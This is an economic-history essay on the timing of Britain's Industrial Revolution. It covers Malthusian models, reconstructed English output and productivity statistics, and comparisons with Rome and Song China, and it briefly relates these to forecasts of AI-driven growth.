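# Why the Industrial Revolution came when it did, and what its timing suggests about future takeoffs

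## What is to be explained

The Industrial Revolution was the change to machine production, coal power and continuing economic growth that took place first in Britain, from about 1760 to 1850. By then, people with modern brains had lived for many thousands of years and had farmed for about ten thousand. They had built empires, printed books and crossed oceans. But none of their economies had sustained growth in output per head (the value of everything an economy produces in a year, divided by its population). *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper to the 2025 Nobel economics prize, charts income per person in Sweden and England from 1300 to 1700 and marks heavy ploughs, windmills, the printing press and Newton's laws of motion on the timeline. Income rises and falls with almost no trend. Over the past two centuries both countries have grown by around 1.5 percent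 a year, with interruptions such as the 1930s but no return to the old pattern.

### The Malthusian economy

In a Malthusian economy, land is limited and population growth eventually cancels gains in income. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who set out the idea in England in 1798. Economic historian Gregory Clark's *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* builds the model from three assumptions: births rise as living standards rise, deaths fall as living standards rise, and living standards fall as population grows.

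The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which rests on the fixed supply of land. Clark imagines a peasant alone on fifty acres, who would do best to raise sheep and cattle and leave them largely untended. With a second worker, the farm could keep milk cows. With more people it could grow grain, and with more still the land could be worked like a garden, hoed by hand and carefully manured. Output rises at every step, but each extra worker adds less than the one before.

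If everyone gets a better plough, harvests improve and income per person rises. Better-fed families have more children, and fewer of those children die, so the population grows. Each person then has a smaller share of the same land, and income per person falls until births and deaths balance again, at the same income as before. The population is now larger, but people live about as well as their great-grandparents did.

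A formula from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, gives the arithmetic:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity (output obtained from given amounts of labour, land and capital), Z is land, L is labour, and α measures how much land matters in production. A plough that raises productivity by 10 percent at first raises the wage by 10 percent. If α is one half, the wage is back where it started once the workforce has grown by 21 percent.

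Economists call the income at which births equal deaths "subsistence", a misleading term because it need not mean hunger. England's population was stable around both 1400 and 1650. According to Clark, an unskilled farm worker's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat around 1400 and nine around 1650, when two pounds would have kept the worker alive and fit for work. In the model, birth and death rates alone set the long-run income, and technology determines only how many people live on it. The model therefore implies that war, disease and bad sanitation made the survivors richer.

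Scholars dispute how tightly the Malthusian trap held. Clark argues that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 lived no better than a remote hunter-gatherer ancestor. But the pull back to subsistence was weak, at least in England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and that the population needed more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports that earlier statistical work on pre-industrial Europe also found that population responded only slightly to wages.

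A society could stay well above its old income for centuries before losing the gains. The historian Jack Goldstone calls such periods efflorescences. Koyama and Rubin, in *How the World Became Rich*, count classical Greece, Rome, the Abbasid Middle East and Song China among the growth spurts that did not last. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, attributes most growth before 1750 to trade and better institutions. He argues in *Long-term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2004) that the Industrial Revolution was new because technology became the main source of growth.

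Voth's *Culture and the Great Escape* describes two lasting ways out of the trap. Population can stop responding to income, or land can become less important to production. Nobody living through the change could be sure that either had happened. Real wages in England did not rise between 1770 and 1817, and Malthus and the economist David Ricardo had good reason to expect any improvement to be temporary.

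### What a growth rate means

The number of years something takes to double is roughly 70 divided by its yearly growth rate in percent. At 0.1 percent a year, income doubles in about 700 years. At 1 percent it doubles in about 70, and at 2 percent, roughly the modern rate in the richest economies, in about 35. An income that grew by 0.1 percent a year from Magna Carta in 1215 would have doubled by about 1910. At 1 percent, it would have grown about a thousandfold over the same period.

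This is also why growth at modern rates has to be recent. Mokyr starts with British income per head in 1890, about $4,100 in 1990 prices, and projects it back 300 years at 1.4 percent a year, the growth rate after 1890. That gives $61 for 1590, less than a sixth of the $400 or so that economists often treat as bare survival. Slower growth is possible, though. Mokyr cites estimates of 0.28 percent a year for Britain and the Netherlands between 1500 and 1820, which doubles income in about 250 years.

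### Three questions, and the usual answers

Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, calls the timing, location and cause of the Industrial Revolution "unsolved puzzles". These are separate questions: why sustained growth began at all, why it began between about 1600 and 1800 rather than in antiquity or the Middle Ages, and why it began in Britain, even though England had only 6 million people in 1760, compared with 270 million in China, 31 million in Japan and at least 100 million in India.

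Explaining why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain is different from explaining why it began when it did. Coal may help explain why Britain went first, but it doesn't explain the date well, since Westminster Palace was burning coal by 1259. The Enlightenment fits the date better, but it also flourished in Italy and Prussia, where no industrial revolution followed. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, finds Britain's lead fairly easy to account for because it had secure property, commercial farming, coal, water power and skilled textile workers. None of these changed remarkably on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, so Crafts thinks the timing is much harder to explain. Voth calculates that England beat China to sustained growth by 0.02 percent of the million years or so of separate human evolution.

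Seven kinds of explanation recur. In institutional accounts, secure property and a Parliament that could restrain the king made investment safe. Robert Allen, the best-known advocate of an explanation based on prices and coal, argues that high wages and cheap energy made labour-saving machines worth inventing in Britain and not elsewhere. Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey emphasise knowledge and culture, pointing to craftsmen and scientists who learned from one another and a society that came to respect commerce and invention. Historians of empire and trade argue that the sea routes to Asia and the Americas enlarged markets and enriched the countries that controlled them. Others argue that Europe's political fragmentation helped because no ruler could suppress an idea across all of its rival states. Population explanations rest either on late marriage and smaller families, which kept wages from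 sinking as far as they did elsewhere, or on sheer numbers, since more people have more ideas. The last explanation is chance, since a few inventions may have been strokes of luck that could have come much earlier or later. Most of these explanations can be combined, and Koyama and Rubin doubt that any single cause is enough.

### Contingency, date and speed

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome, or its date, would have differed if small or accidental things had been different. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, links it to sensitivity to initial conditions and distinguishes it from both chance and the absence of causes. When a marble is released on a ridge, every part of its path has a cause, but a breath of air decides which valley it ends up in. If the marble is dropped into a bowl, the same breath changes its route but not where it comes to rest.

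An event can be almost certain to happen eventually even though its date depends on chance. Crafts suggests that conditions in Britain may have made a key technical advance unlikely in any one year but likely over the long run. If the yearly chance was 0.5 percent, the breakthrough would be more likely than not within 140 years and about 92 percent likely within 500, but nobody could have predicted the decade.

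A takeoff is the passage from near-zero growth to sustained growth, or from one growth rate to a much higher one. When it starts is a separate question from how fast it runs, so a late takeoff can be slow and an early one fast. People confuse the two partly because a chart of the last ten thousand years shows income staying flat and then going straight up. Clark writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that efficiency growth rose from near zero to nearly 1 percent a year "in the blink of an eye", meaning about fifty years either side of 1800. That is short compared with ten thousand years of farming, but it spanned three or four generations.

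Measured year by year, the British takeoff was slow. Crafts estimates that total output grew by less than 2 percent a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and much of that growth went to support a larger population. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect nearly a hundred years after the patent. Early engines burned too much coal, and engineers did not understand them well. Some of the obstacles that slowed the spread of machines, such as weak science and small markets, had probably also delayed their invention. But the obstacles to invention and to spread need not be the same, so a ten-thousand-year wait for the Industrial Revolution is not enough by itself to predict how fast the next takeoff would go.

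That matters to people who study AI and the long-term future, because they hope for or fear another growth acceleration and have few past cases to learn from. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the Industrial Revolution as by far the best-studied case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI and robots could remove human labour as the main bottleneck to industrial growth; at 20 to 30 percent a year, world output would double every three or four years. According to an article in the IMF's magazine (2025), AI is likely to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though perhaps without spectacular growth. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026), reduces the forecasting problem to a choice of anchor: the past 150 years of steady 2 percent growth in American income per head, or the much longer record in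 which world output has doubled faster and faster. Whether industrialisation depended on luck also matters for the long-term future. If many paths led to industry, a civilisation that collapsed would probably industrialise again, but if only a lucky one did, it might not.

### Why the starting dates differ

Sources date the start of the Industrial Revolution anywhere from about 1600 to about 1800, and a few put it earlier. Much of the disagreement arises because they are dating different things. In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr sorts historians into four schools by what they think mattered most: competitive markets, the factory and the firm, national income, or technology.

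Textbooks usually date the Industrial Revolution to 1760, which suits historians of technology because it falls just before 1769, when James Watt patented the separate condenser, which made steam engines more fuel-efficient, and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a spinning machine. Economists who look for a jump in the efficiency of the whole economy tend to choose about 1800, and those who look for lasting gains in wages find them only from the 1820s.

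The date 1688 is different because it marks a proposed cause. Parliament gained the upper hand over the king in that year's Glorious Revolution, and Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this made property secure and so helped capitalism rise. Hodgson, in *1688 and All That*, objects that English property had been relatively secure since the thirteenth century. Clark objects that the Industrial Revolution came some 80 years later, an uncomfortably long gap for this explanation.

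The case for a start in 1600 rests on evidence about occupations and productivity. The University of Cambridge's *'Nation of makers'* (2024) reports that the share of working men who made goods rose from 28 to 42 percent over the seventeenth century. Most of them worked in workshops and cottages without powered machinery. Bouscasse and colleagues also date the start of productivity growth to 1600.

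The dates given for different changes can all be right: men could have left farming in the 1600s, inventors filed their patents in the 1760s and wages started to rise in the 1820s. But the findings on productivity do conflict. Clark sees little sign of productivity growth in England between 1540 and 1760, while Bouscasse and colleagues find two centuries of slow growth before 1800. Both use records of wages, prices, rents and population that were collected for other purposes.

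## Reconstructed statistics: when growth in England began

England held its first census in 1801, and governments did not measure national output until the twentieth century. Historians estimate earlier population and output from the records of landlords, churches and tax collectors. Some add up what the economy produced, while others start from what people earned. Their results differ sharply for the Middle Ages, and the higher the estimate of medieval income, the less later growth there is to explain.

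### Adding up output

*British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to add up production. Farming was the largest sector, and it left good records. On many medieval estates, an official called the reeve ran the land that the lord farmed directly and accounted for its crops and animals. *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (Broadberry 2024) explains how the team used these accounts to estimate national output. For each crop, they took the yield per acre, subtracted the grain kept for seed and fodder, and multiplied the rest by the number of acres planted with that crop nationwide. For livestock, they estimated the number of animals, the share that gave milk, wool or meat, and the yield per animal.

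The manorial accounts stop in 1492. Inventories of farmers' estates cover 1553 to 1720, and farm account books continue from there. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) describes how the team filled the gap between 1492 and 1553 by estimating how much food people would have bought at the wages and prices of the time. The industrial figures draw on wool exports, the dues on tin, the number of working blast furnaces and the book titles in the British Library. Services are harder to measure, so the team assumed that housing and domestic service grew as fast as the population. Population figures before 1541 come from the number of tenants on a sample of manors.

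The medieval estimates depend heavily on some of their assumptions. Lords directly farmed no more than 25 to 30 percent of agricultural land, and the team assumed that peasants got the same yields as lords. Historians also disagree about how much land was ploughed. The team used a figure of 12.75 million acres for 1290, which Clark considers too low. Broadberry replies that Clark's figure is over 4 million acres more than England ploughed in 1871, and that working so much extra land would have taken a third of a million more animals.

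### A slower Industrial Revolution

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described the Industrial Revolution as a "take-off", in which investment surged and cotton and iron quickly lifted the whole economy. The economic historian Knick Harley lowered the growth estimates in 1982. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (1985) also argued that growth from the 1780s to the 1820s was "considerably slower" than historians had thought.

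Growth was slow partly because the famous industries were small. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of workers, according to Crafts. If a tenth of an economy grows by 5 percent a year and the rest by 1 percent, the whole grows by only 1.4 percent. Crafts estimates that output per head grew by 0.4 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 0.9 percent from 1830 to 1860.

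The revision also changed historians' view of Britain before 1760. If Britain grew slowly on the way to its mid-nineteenth-century income, it must have been richer in 1760 than they had assumed, and so must have grown before then.

Later research found that Britain in the mid-eighteenth century was also more industrial than Crafts and Harley had believed. Fewer people therefore moved into industry during the Industrial Revolution, and output per industrial worker must have risen faster than they had calculated. Crafts concludes that their view of the whole economy still holds. His *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2021) finds that productivity growth reached its nineteenth-century peak only after 1850.

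### Six centuries of output per head

The series from 1270 let researchers look for the earlier growth directly. These are Broadberry's growth rates for selected periods, in percent a year. They cover England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

| Period | Output per head | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76 | −1.06 | −0.30 |
| 1500s–1550s | −0.14 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
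| 1600s–1650s | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.34 | 2.08 |

Output per head grew as fast after the Black Death reached England in 1348 as it did in the early nineteenth century, but the plague had killed so many people that the survivors had more land and equipment each. Population also fell slightly in the late seventeenth century. After 1800, output per head rose while the population was growing faster than in any earlier period in the table.

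Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead more because its economy rarely shrank than because it grew fast. Italy and Spain also had growth spurts, but then lost much of their gains. *British business cycles, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) finds that British recessions tended to become milder after about 1670.

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested the series for changes in trend. They estimate that output per head grew by 0.03 percent a year before 1663, 0.84 percent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 percent from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 percent after that. They picked the break years by eye, starting from the historians' own account, and then checked that nearby years fitted no better. When they used a smoothing method that needs no break years, year-to-year swings were so large that no difference in trend growth was statistically significant.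 They also report that another team, using the same series extended to 2011, put the breaks at 1582 and 1853. The output figures point to growth before the Industrial Revolution but don't establish the decade in which it began.

### Clark's puzzle

Clark used incomes to build a series for productivity in England that begins in 1209. In a competitive economy, everything produced is paid out as wages, rent or returns on capital. If these payments rise faster than prices, the economy must be getting more out of the same inputs, so a weighted average of their growth relative to prices measures productivity growth.

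The result is odd because it implies that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, as Bouscasse and colleagues point out. By contrast, Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850. Clark (2010) calls the very high medieval figures the main puzzle in the data. An error in that version also created a false drop of about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s, but the puzzle remains in the corrected series.

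Day wages may be part of the problem, because Clark's estimates of output per head assume that people always worked the same number of days a year. A labourer whose day wage stays the same but who works 300 days instead of 200 earns 50 percent more. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared day wages with the pay of workers on annual contracts. They inferred that the working year shortened after the Black Death, returned to its old length by the early seventeenth century and then kept getting longer. Broadberry and colleagues suggest that such changes could explain why output per head rose over the centuries while day wages did not. But historians disagree about how much the working year changed.

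Clark's wage evidence is less puzzling when combined with population data. His 2007 paper *The long march of history* finds that the economy's efficiency did not change from 1250 to 1600 and that changes in population caused all the movement in wages.

### The Black Death as an experiment

Bouscasse and colleagues turn that idea into a measurement. They write the wage formula from the Malthusian model in logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition:

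w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real daily wage, a is the logarithm of productivity and l is the logarithm of the number of workers. The constant φ combines the factors the model holds fixed, including the amount of land. The number α measures how steeply wages fall when more people work the same land.

Historians have records of wages and population, but none of productivity. Given a value for α, they can rearrange the equation to calculate productivity as the residual: a = w − φ + αl. But α is hard to estimate, because population affects wages, high wages can make a population grow, and better technology can raise both.

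Using the Black Death avoids this problem because the deaths had little to do with English wages or technology. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s and assume that the deaths affected wages far more than any change in productivity did. The rise in log wages divided by the fall in log population then gives α. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague.

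The estimate of α is 0.70, so if half the workers died and productivity stayed the same, wages would be multiplied by 2 to the power of 0.70, a rise of about 62 percent.

Given that slope, productivity barely grew over three centuries, despite large swings in wages. England lost half its people between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed what the old relationship implied for a population of that size.

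Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth with three versions of the model. The figures are in percent a decade.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land free to matter less after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which productivity does not grow from 1250 to 1590, then grows by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Two percent a decade is only about 0.2 percent a year, but over two centuries it raises productivity by almost half. The 95 percent ranges are fairly wide, at 1 to 4 percent a decade for 1600 to 1800 and 3 to 8 percent for 1810 to 1860. An earlier version of the paper had slightly higher rates, 3 and 6 percent a decade, and letting the length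 of the working year vary gives the same two figures. The finding of no growth before 1600 is more robust than the exact rates afterwards.

The 1600 date is uncertain. The simplest version gives a 59 percent chance that growth picked up before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it did so before 1680. The fuller versions support 1600 more strongly.

Productivity growth could have started in 1600 even though, in the output series, output per head fell slightly in the first half of the seventeenth century. The population was growing by about 5 percent a decade, which with a slope of 0.70 would have lowered wages by about 3.5 percent a decade. The simplest version puts productivity growth at 3.2 percent a decade between 1600 and 1640, so productivity could have risen for decades while population growth roughly cancelled out its effect on wages.

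### Why land came to matter less

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Under the earlier relationship between population and wages, tripling the population would have cut wages by more than half if nothing else had changed. Wages rose instead, so either productivity had risen sharply or extra workers no longer crowded the land as they once had.

Bouscasse and colleagues use rents to separate the two. Rents rose only modestly as workers and machines multiplied, though landowners could have charged far more if land had remained as important as before. In the version with capital, they estimate that α, the percentage increase in output from 1 percent more land, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860.

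Energy was the main reason. Food for people, fodder for draught animals and wood for fires had all needed land to grow on. Coal supplied energy without using that land. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, almost entirely because of coal.

This explains the gap between the last two rows of the table. If the importance of land is held constant, productivity must have grown 16 percent a decade after 1810 to explain why wages rose despite the crowding. If the importance of land is allowed to fall, 5 percent is enough. Output growth is the same in both cases, and Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in the model determines whether the difference is called productivity growth or structural change (a shift in what production depends on). Replacing fodder and firewood with coal was also a technical achievement, so the smaller figure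 does not mean that invention mattered less.

The change had a large effect on how rich workers could eventually become. In the model, the wage settles in the long run at

w̄ = μ/(αγ) + constant

where w̄ is the logarithm of the long-run wage, μ is productivity growth and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. Because α is in the denominator, the same productivity growth supports higher wages when land matters less. With the pre-industrial value of α, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold. With the value for 1860, it would raise them eighteenfold. These figures come from the version in which the length of the working year varies. Some writers on AI now make a similar argument about human labour.

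Slower growth could also make a Malthusian economy richer for a long time. If growth were 3 percent a decade and land were as important as before, wages would eventually double. Bouscasse and colleagues think this is how Goldstone's efflorescences could have lasted for centuries.

### Leaving the farm before the factory

Occupational records provide a check on the date that does not depend on wages. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2018), in *Structural Change and Economic Growth in the British Economy*, used probate and apprenticeship records, which often name a man's trade, to estimate how many men worked in each sector. The share working in English agriculture fell rapidly between the early seventeenth century and the beginning of the eighteenth. An earlier version, *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion*, emphasizes the mid-seventeenth century as a turning point. The University of Cambridge's occupational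 project, led by the historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor, also finds a large move into manufacturing during the seventeenth century.

Broadberry's figures for the whole labour force show the same pattern. Agriculture employed 58 percent of workers in 1522, 39 percent in 1700 and 37 percent in 1759. So most of the shift from farming to industry that had taken place by 1800 happened before the first factories. The population was growing while the share of workers in farming fell, so each farm worker was probably producing more, unless food imports made up the difference.

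It is less clear whether the new industrial workers were becoming more productive. Wallis and colleagues link the shift to rising productivity, especially in industry. But Broadberry estimates that output per industrial worker grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 1522 and 1700, compared with 1.23 percent between 1801 and 1851. Although the earlier average could hide a late improvement, industry seems to have grown mostly by adding workers before 1760. Machines greatly increased output per worker only later.

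### The case for and against 1688

The dates are a problem for one of the best-known institutional explanations. If the Glorious Revolution started growth by making property secure, as North and Weingast argued, productivity growth should have begun, or at least sped up, after 1688.

In the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, productivity had already risen by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2 percent a decade from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5 percent a decade from 1680 to 1810, so there is little sign of a jump after 1680. Crafts and Mills estimate that growth in output per head sped up in the 1660s and slowed after 1707. Wales had the same Crown and Parliament as England, but men's occupations there changed little, so national institutions cannot have been enough on their own.

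The economy may also have influenced politics. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War of 1642 to 1651 and the Glorious Revolution. Their argument fits the view that growth began around 1600.

In June 2026 Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood restated the case for 1688 in Works in Progress' *How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs* (NIMBYs, from "not in my back yard", are people who block nearby development). They argue that property rights had been too strong and too tangled. Many people held claims on the same farmland, rigid inheritance rules discouraged improvement, and nobody took responsibility for the roads. After 1688 Parliament used its new power to reorganise these rights, mostly with the owners' consent. Reformers elsewhere failed.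 In 1776 the French minister Turgot tried to liberalise property and replace various taxes with a single land tax, but the Parlement of Paris, a law court, refused to register the edict.

This version has an answer to Hodgson's objection that English property was already fairly secure, since it is about making property easier to reorganise. The dates are still a problem, because England was already growing before Parliament gained the power to make these changes. This version is more convincing as an explanation of why growth continued in England when it had faded in other parts of Europe. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that reorganising property may have helped to sustain English growth.

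The Civil War is harder to rule out as a cause, because the estimated probability that growth began before 1640 is only 59 percent. If growth did begin around 1600, there are many other possible causes, and timing alone is not enough to choose between them. Henry VIII had seized the monasteries' land and sold much of it, printing had made books cheaper, and more people could read. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, and the East India Company was founded in 1600.

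### What wages and population leave open

Productivity in these models is a residual, the part of wages that population, land and capital do not explain. It includes better tools, but also better laws, profits from trade and the exploitation of colonies. The method also assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. The results would not change if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, but if underpayment shrank as workers became freer to move, the resulting rise in wages would look like productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues expect this bias to be small because the change was probably slow.

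The model also allows average growth to change only twice, once between 1550 and 1800 and once in 1810, a date the researchers fixed in advance. A gradual acceleration would therefore appear as two steps.

The data also cannot distinguish no growth before 1600 from extremely slow growth. The economist Michael Kremer's estimates of world population imply that productivity grew about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which Bouscasse and colleagues say is well within their margin of error. At that rate, productivity would rise only about 13 percent in three centuries but would more than triple in three thousand years. Zero growth would mean that something new happened in the seventeenth century, while very slow growth would mean that the Industrial Revolution could have been the late stage of a very long build-up.

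English records also cannot show whether growth of 2 percent a decade would have lasted without coal and machines. Other societies had grown for a century or more and then stopped, and seventeenth-century England might have been on its way to doing the same.

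## Comparisons with Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic

Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic all grew richer for a time, as England did in the seventeenth century, but none of them industrialised on its own. They had many of the things historians use to explain Britain's success, so factors such as good banks and busy ports were not enough to cause industrialisation.

### Efflorescences

Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argued that many societies fitted neither of the categories into which economic historians used to divide the past, Malthusian stagnation and modern growth. An efflorescence starts with a cluster of improvements, perhaps in farming, shipping or the use of wind and water. Trade in the new products brings further gains, and for a few decades population and income per head rise together. Eventually the improvements have spread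 as far as they can, no new cluster follows, and population growth stops incomes from rising further. Goldstone's examples include Athens under Pericles, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Song China, the Baghdad caliphate, Europe in the age of cathedrals, Renaissance Italy and Golden Age Holland.

These episodes usually ended in a plateau. People kept the new techniques and equipment, so incomes could stay near their new level for generations unless war or plague intervened. Broadberry attributes Britain's lead largely to its having kept its gains, but Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, replies that keeping them was normal. Income per head in central and northern Italy was the same in 1750 as in 1500, about 40 percent above the steady level in England from 1400 to 1650, and no industrial revolution followed there.

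Peak incomes were also similar. Goldstone puts the highest pre-industrial income at about $1,800 a head in 1990 prices. Britain and the Netherlands in 1750 were both within 15 percent of Italy's peak around 1450, and Britain was only about 20 percent richer than Italy had been under Augustus. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, accept a similar ceiling of $1,500 to $2,000 for small states and attribute it to limited energy. Goldstone warns that comparisons across such different economies carry "enormous risks and likely errors". The estimates are good enough to show that Britain in 1750 was not several times richer than its predecessors, but not to rank societies whose incomes differ by a tenth.

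### Rome

Between about 100 BC and AD 200, the Roman Empire joined the Mediterranean in one currency and customs area and kept it fairly free of pirates. Devereaux explains in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* how this raised output. Farmers who cannot rely on markets grow a little of everything in case one crop fails. When trade is safe, they can grow what suits their land and buy the rest. Archaeologists have found jars of North African and Spanish olive oil as far away as Britain. Watermills and better olive presses spread through the empire, and animal bones suggest that people ate more meat.

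Nobody knows how much richer this made the Romans. Devereaux mentions estimates of a gain of around 25 percent and calls them very speculative. If the gain took three centuries, growth averaged about 0.07 percent a year. Much of the gain came from peace and open trade, and it disappeared when the political order that provided them collapsed.

Devereaux argues that Rome was never close to an industrial revolution because it lacked a particular chain of needs and inventions. The British had cleared most of their woods, so they heated their homes with coal. Once they had used up the coal near the surface, they dug deeper and the mines flooded. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could pump out the water, but it burned so much fuel that it made sense only where coal was almost free. Decades of use at the mines gave engineers a reason to improve it. By the time engines could turn machinery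 smoothly, the textile industry had spinning machines that needed power.

The Romans burned some coal but relied mostly on wood. They drained deep mines, but mainly for precious metals, so they had no cheap fuel at the pithead. They spun thread on hand-held drop spindles, and their usual loom was roughly ten times less efficient than one with a flying shuttle, so weavers could not have used much more thread. Hero of Alexandria's spinning steam device did no useful work, and the Romans lacked the experience of making strong, accurate cylinders that Europeans later gained from three centuries of building cannon.

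Some commenters on Devereaux's essay thought it made too much of coal and too little of culture and institutions. One cited an estimate that switching from coal to firewood would have cost England about 5 percent of its national income. Another replied that this was a heavy burden in a country where most output went on bare necessities. The spinning half of the chain depends less on coal than the pumping half. As Devereaux notes, mill owners first used water power, and the Romans had watermills and needed cloth. A shortage of deep coal mines doesn't explain why the Romans had no spinning machine.

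India's role in the chain is also doubtful. Devereaux credits British conquests there with supplying cotton and asks what would have happened if Spain or Portugal had controlled India instead. But O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, traces Lancashire's raw cotton to slave plantations in the Americas. Part of what Britain took from India was skill in making and printing cloth.

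Slavery may have weakened the incentive to save labour in Rome without removing it. An older explanation for why Rome did not industrialise is that slave owners had little reason to buy machines, but slaves cost money to buy and feed, and Roman landowners did invest in mills and presses.

Devereaux accepts that there could have been other routes to industry, so the missing links show only that Rome could not have followed the British one. Several of the links, including the spinning wheel and cannon founding, were invented long after Rome fell, so Rome may have been too early whatever its institutions. Its prosperity still shows that large markets and long peace can make a farming economy more efficient without bringing it closer to using a new source of energy.

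### Song China

Song China (960–1279) had much that Rome lacked. According to *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025), ironmakers commonly smelted with coke in the eleventh century. Spinners had the spinning wheel by the thirteenth, and workshops later powered spinning machinery from a central source. Shipyards built ocean-going junks larger and more seaworthy than any European ship. Farmers had seed drills and a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. Woodblock printing was common, and the craftsman Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg.

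The most famous statistic about the Song economy, the historian Robert Hartwell's 1962 estimate that China produced 150,000 tons of iron in 1078, is probably too high. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, prefer a later estimate of about 13,500 tons. Hartwell seems often to have assumed that government quotas were a tenth of output and multiplied them by ten. The lower figure adds up the iron that the state bought or used for coins, so it may miss some private sales. For a population of roughly 94 million, Hartwell's estimate works out to 1.6 kilograms of iron per person and the later one to about 140 grams.

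The estimates of total output are more informative. These figures come from the 2021 revision by Broadberry and colleagues, with 1840 set at 100.

| Year | Total output | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 138 |
| 1020 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 170 |
| 1080 | 33.2 | 22.9 | 145 |
| 1120 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 122 |
| 1400 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 128 |
| 1620 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 136 |
| 1700 | 57.6 | 33.5 | 172 |
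| 1750 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 121 |
| 1800 | 89.8 | 82.9 | 108 |
| 1840 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Total output almost tripled between 980 and 1120, but population more than tripled. Output per head peaked in 1020, half a century before the iron boom, and then fell by 28 percent over the next hundred years. Champa rice helped raise yields by about 18 percent, but this was not enough to offset the decline in land per person. Broadberry and Zhai find that productivity did grow under the Northern Song, the dynasty's first period. Population growth cancelled the benefit, much as the Malthusian model predicts.

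Some parts of Song China were much richer than the average. Broadberry and Guan (2022), in *Regional Variation of GDP per Head within China, 1080–1850*, estimate that income around the capital, Kaifeng, was just over $1,850 a head in about 1080, as high as in any European country before the eighteenth century. They call this figure speculative, and it assumes that grain yields near Kaifeng matched the national average. The comparison also favors Kaifeng because it sets a capital and its surroundings against whole countries.

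Invasion is at most part of the reason the Song boom ended, because output per head had been falling for a century before Jurchen armies from the north-east captured Kaifeng in 1127. The Mongols completed their conquest of the south in 1279, and in 1400 China had 43 percent fewer people than in 1120, even though the Ming dynasty ruled a larger territory than the Northern Song. Metal production was also far lower under the Ming, partly because the state made fewer coins and weapons. By 1700 output per head was back at its Song peak, and again no industrial revolution followed.

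The British historian of science Joseph Needham asked why China, after leading the world in technology for so long, did not have a scientific and industrial revolution. Broadberry and Zhai report the economist Justin Yifu Lin's answer. Before modern science, most inventions came from experience, as farmers and craftsmen noticed better ways of doing their work. China had more farmers and craftsmen than anywhere else, so it had more inventions. When Europeans began to invent by experiment, the number of workers mattered less. Lin argues that China did not make this change because its bureaucracy and political and ideological unity held back science. The examinations for government office rewarded mastery of the Confucian classics, which gave able people little reason to study nature.

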